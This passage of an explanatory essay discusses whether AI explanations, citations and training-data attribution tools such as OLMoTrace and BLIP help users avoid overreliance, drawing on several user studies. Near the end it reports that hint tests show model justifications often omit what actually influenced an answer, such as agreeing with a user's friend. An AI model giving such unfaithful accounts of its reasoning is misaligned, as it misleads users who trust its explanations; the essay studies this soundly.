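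The language model's explanations therefore improved both rates, and people who read them did better than the model alone. These results probably differ from Kim and colleagues' partly because an LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it. Readers can check an explanation against the question, whereas a question about Brazil's population doesn't help them check the figures in an explanation. But this can't be the whole reason, because readers could check the experts' explanations in the same way and benefited much less from them.

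#### Warnings and missing answers

Developers can also warn people or make them work harder. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about an interface that links claims to evidence, summarizes several experiments on both approaches. Simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can be effective. Highlighting low-confidence words or withholding the direct answer also reduced overreliance, but often took people more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. Measuring only overreliance would therefore have overstated the success of these designs.

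### Would training documents help?

Participants in these experiments never saw the training documents behind an answer. The ratings for OLMoTrace measure how relevant its documents are, not whether users who see them accept fewer wrong answers. The experiments on citations don't show whether seeing training documents has that effect either, because a training document can influence an answer without containing it.

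A small study of BLIP, a related tool, gives some idea of what people may want. BLIP traces an answer to passages in the documents that the model received with the question, rather than to the model's training data. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people each considered 12 scenarios and thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time. One participant found evidence more trustworthy if it shared keywords with the question and answer.

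If users of training-data tools feel the same way, they may prefer documents that match the answer's wording to documents that influenced it more. That preference could make some errors more convincing. A popular misconception appears in thousands of training documents, so a tool that finds matching text could show ten pages that repeat it. An influence method might show pages on other subjects, which people could dismiss as irrelevant even if those pages did influence the answer.

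Kim and colleagues' design would be a good way to test these predictions. People would see right and wrong answers with matching documents, influential documents, random documents or none. Some of the wrong answers would need to appear in the training data and others not, because the documents could make the first kind harder to notice but help people notice the second. Researchers would also need to ask people what they thought the documents showed, since a list of matches is easy to misread.

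### Does a layer have to be faithful to be useful?

A faithful layer can still be little help in judging an answer. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter from memory, and the justification accurately describes the answer as recalled. The user still has to look up the diameter, because models recall false claims as well as true ones.

A faithful layer may also include information that the model needed but a person doesn't. In the BLIP study, one passage said "we employed 29,239 people". The tool added an earlier mention of Amazon, which the model needed to identify "we", but participants worked that out without it. Showing exactly what the model depended on therefore sometimes means showing more than readers want.

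An unfaithful justification can still be a good way to check an answer. For example, a reader can check the doubling argument about the Moon by looking up the radius and doubling it, whether or not the model did that calculation.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, Theta did not exist, and ChatGPT wrote its explanations to defend answers the researchers had already chosen. So none of the explanations could faithfully describe how Theta had reached its answer. But the explanation about Brazil still helped people reject a wrong answer, because it contained two numbers they could compare.

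This works only if the reader can check the facts as well as the steps. A model that wrongly guessed 3,745 km for the Moon's diameter could write that the radius is 1,872.5 km and that doubling it gives 3,745 km. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader who checks only that will become more confident in a wrong answer. Most of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained no contradiction, and people accepted more than four fifths of the answers that came with those explanations.

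Faithfulness matters more when users can't check the answer themselves and have to decide whether the system had a good reason for it. Someone who asks a difficult medical question and mentions a friend's guess would want to know if the model just agreed with the friend. A medical argument for the same conclusion hides this, even if every sentence in it is true. The hint tests showed that justifications often leave out such influences.

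Many users also assume that a justification is faithful. In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Some based this on the step-by-step format and others on the citations. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected the idea. A reader can check the doubling argument whether or not the model used it, but one who accepts the diameter because the system appears to have calculated it is relying on a calculation that may never have happened.
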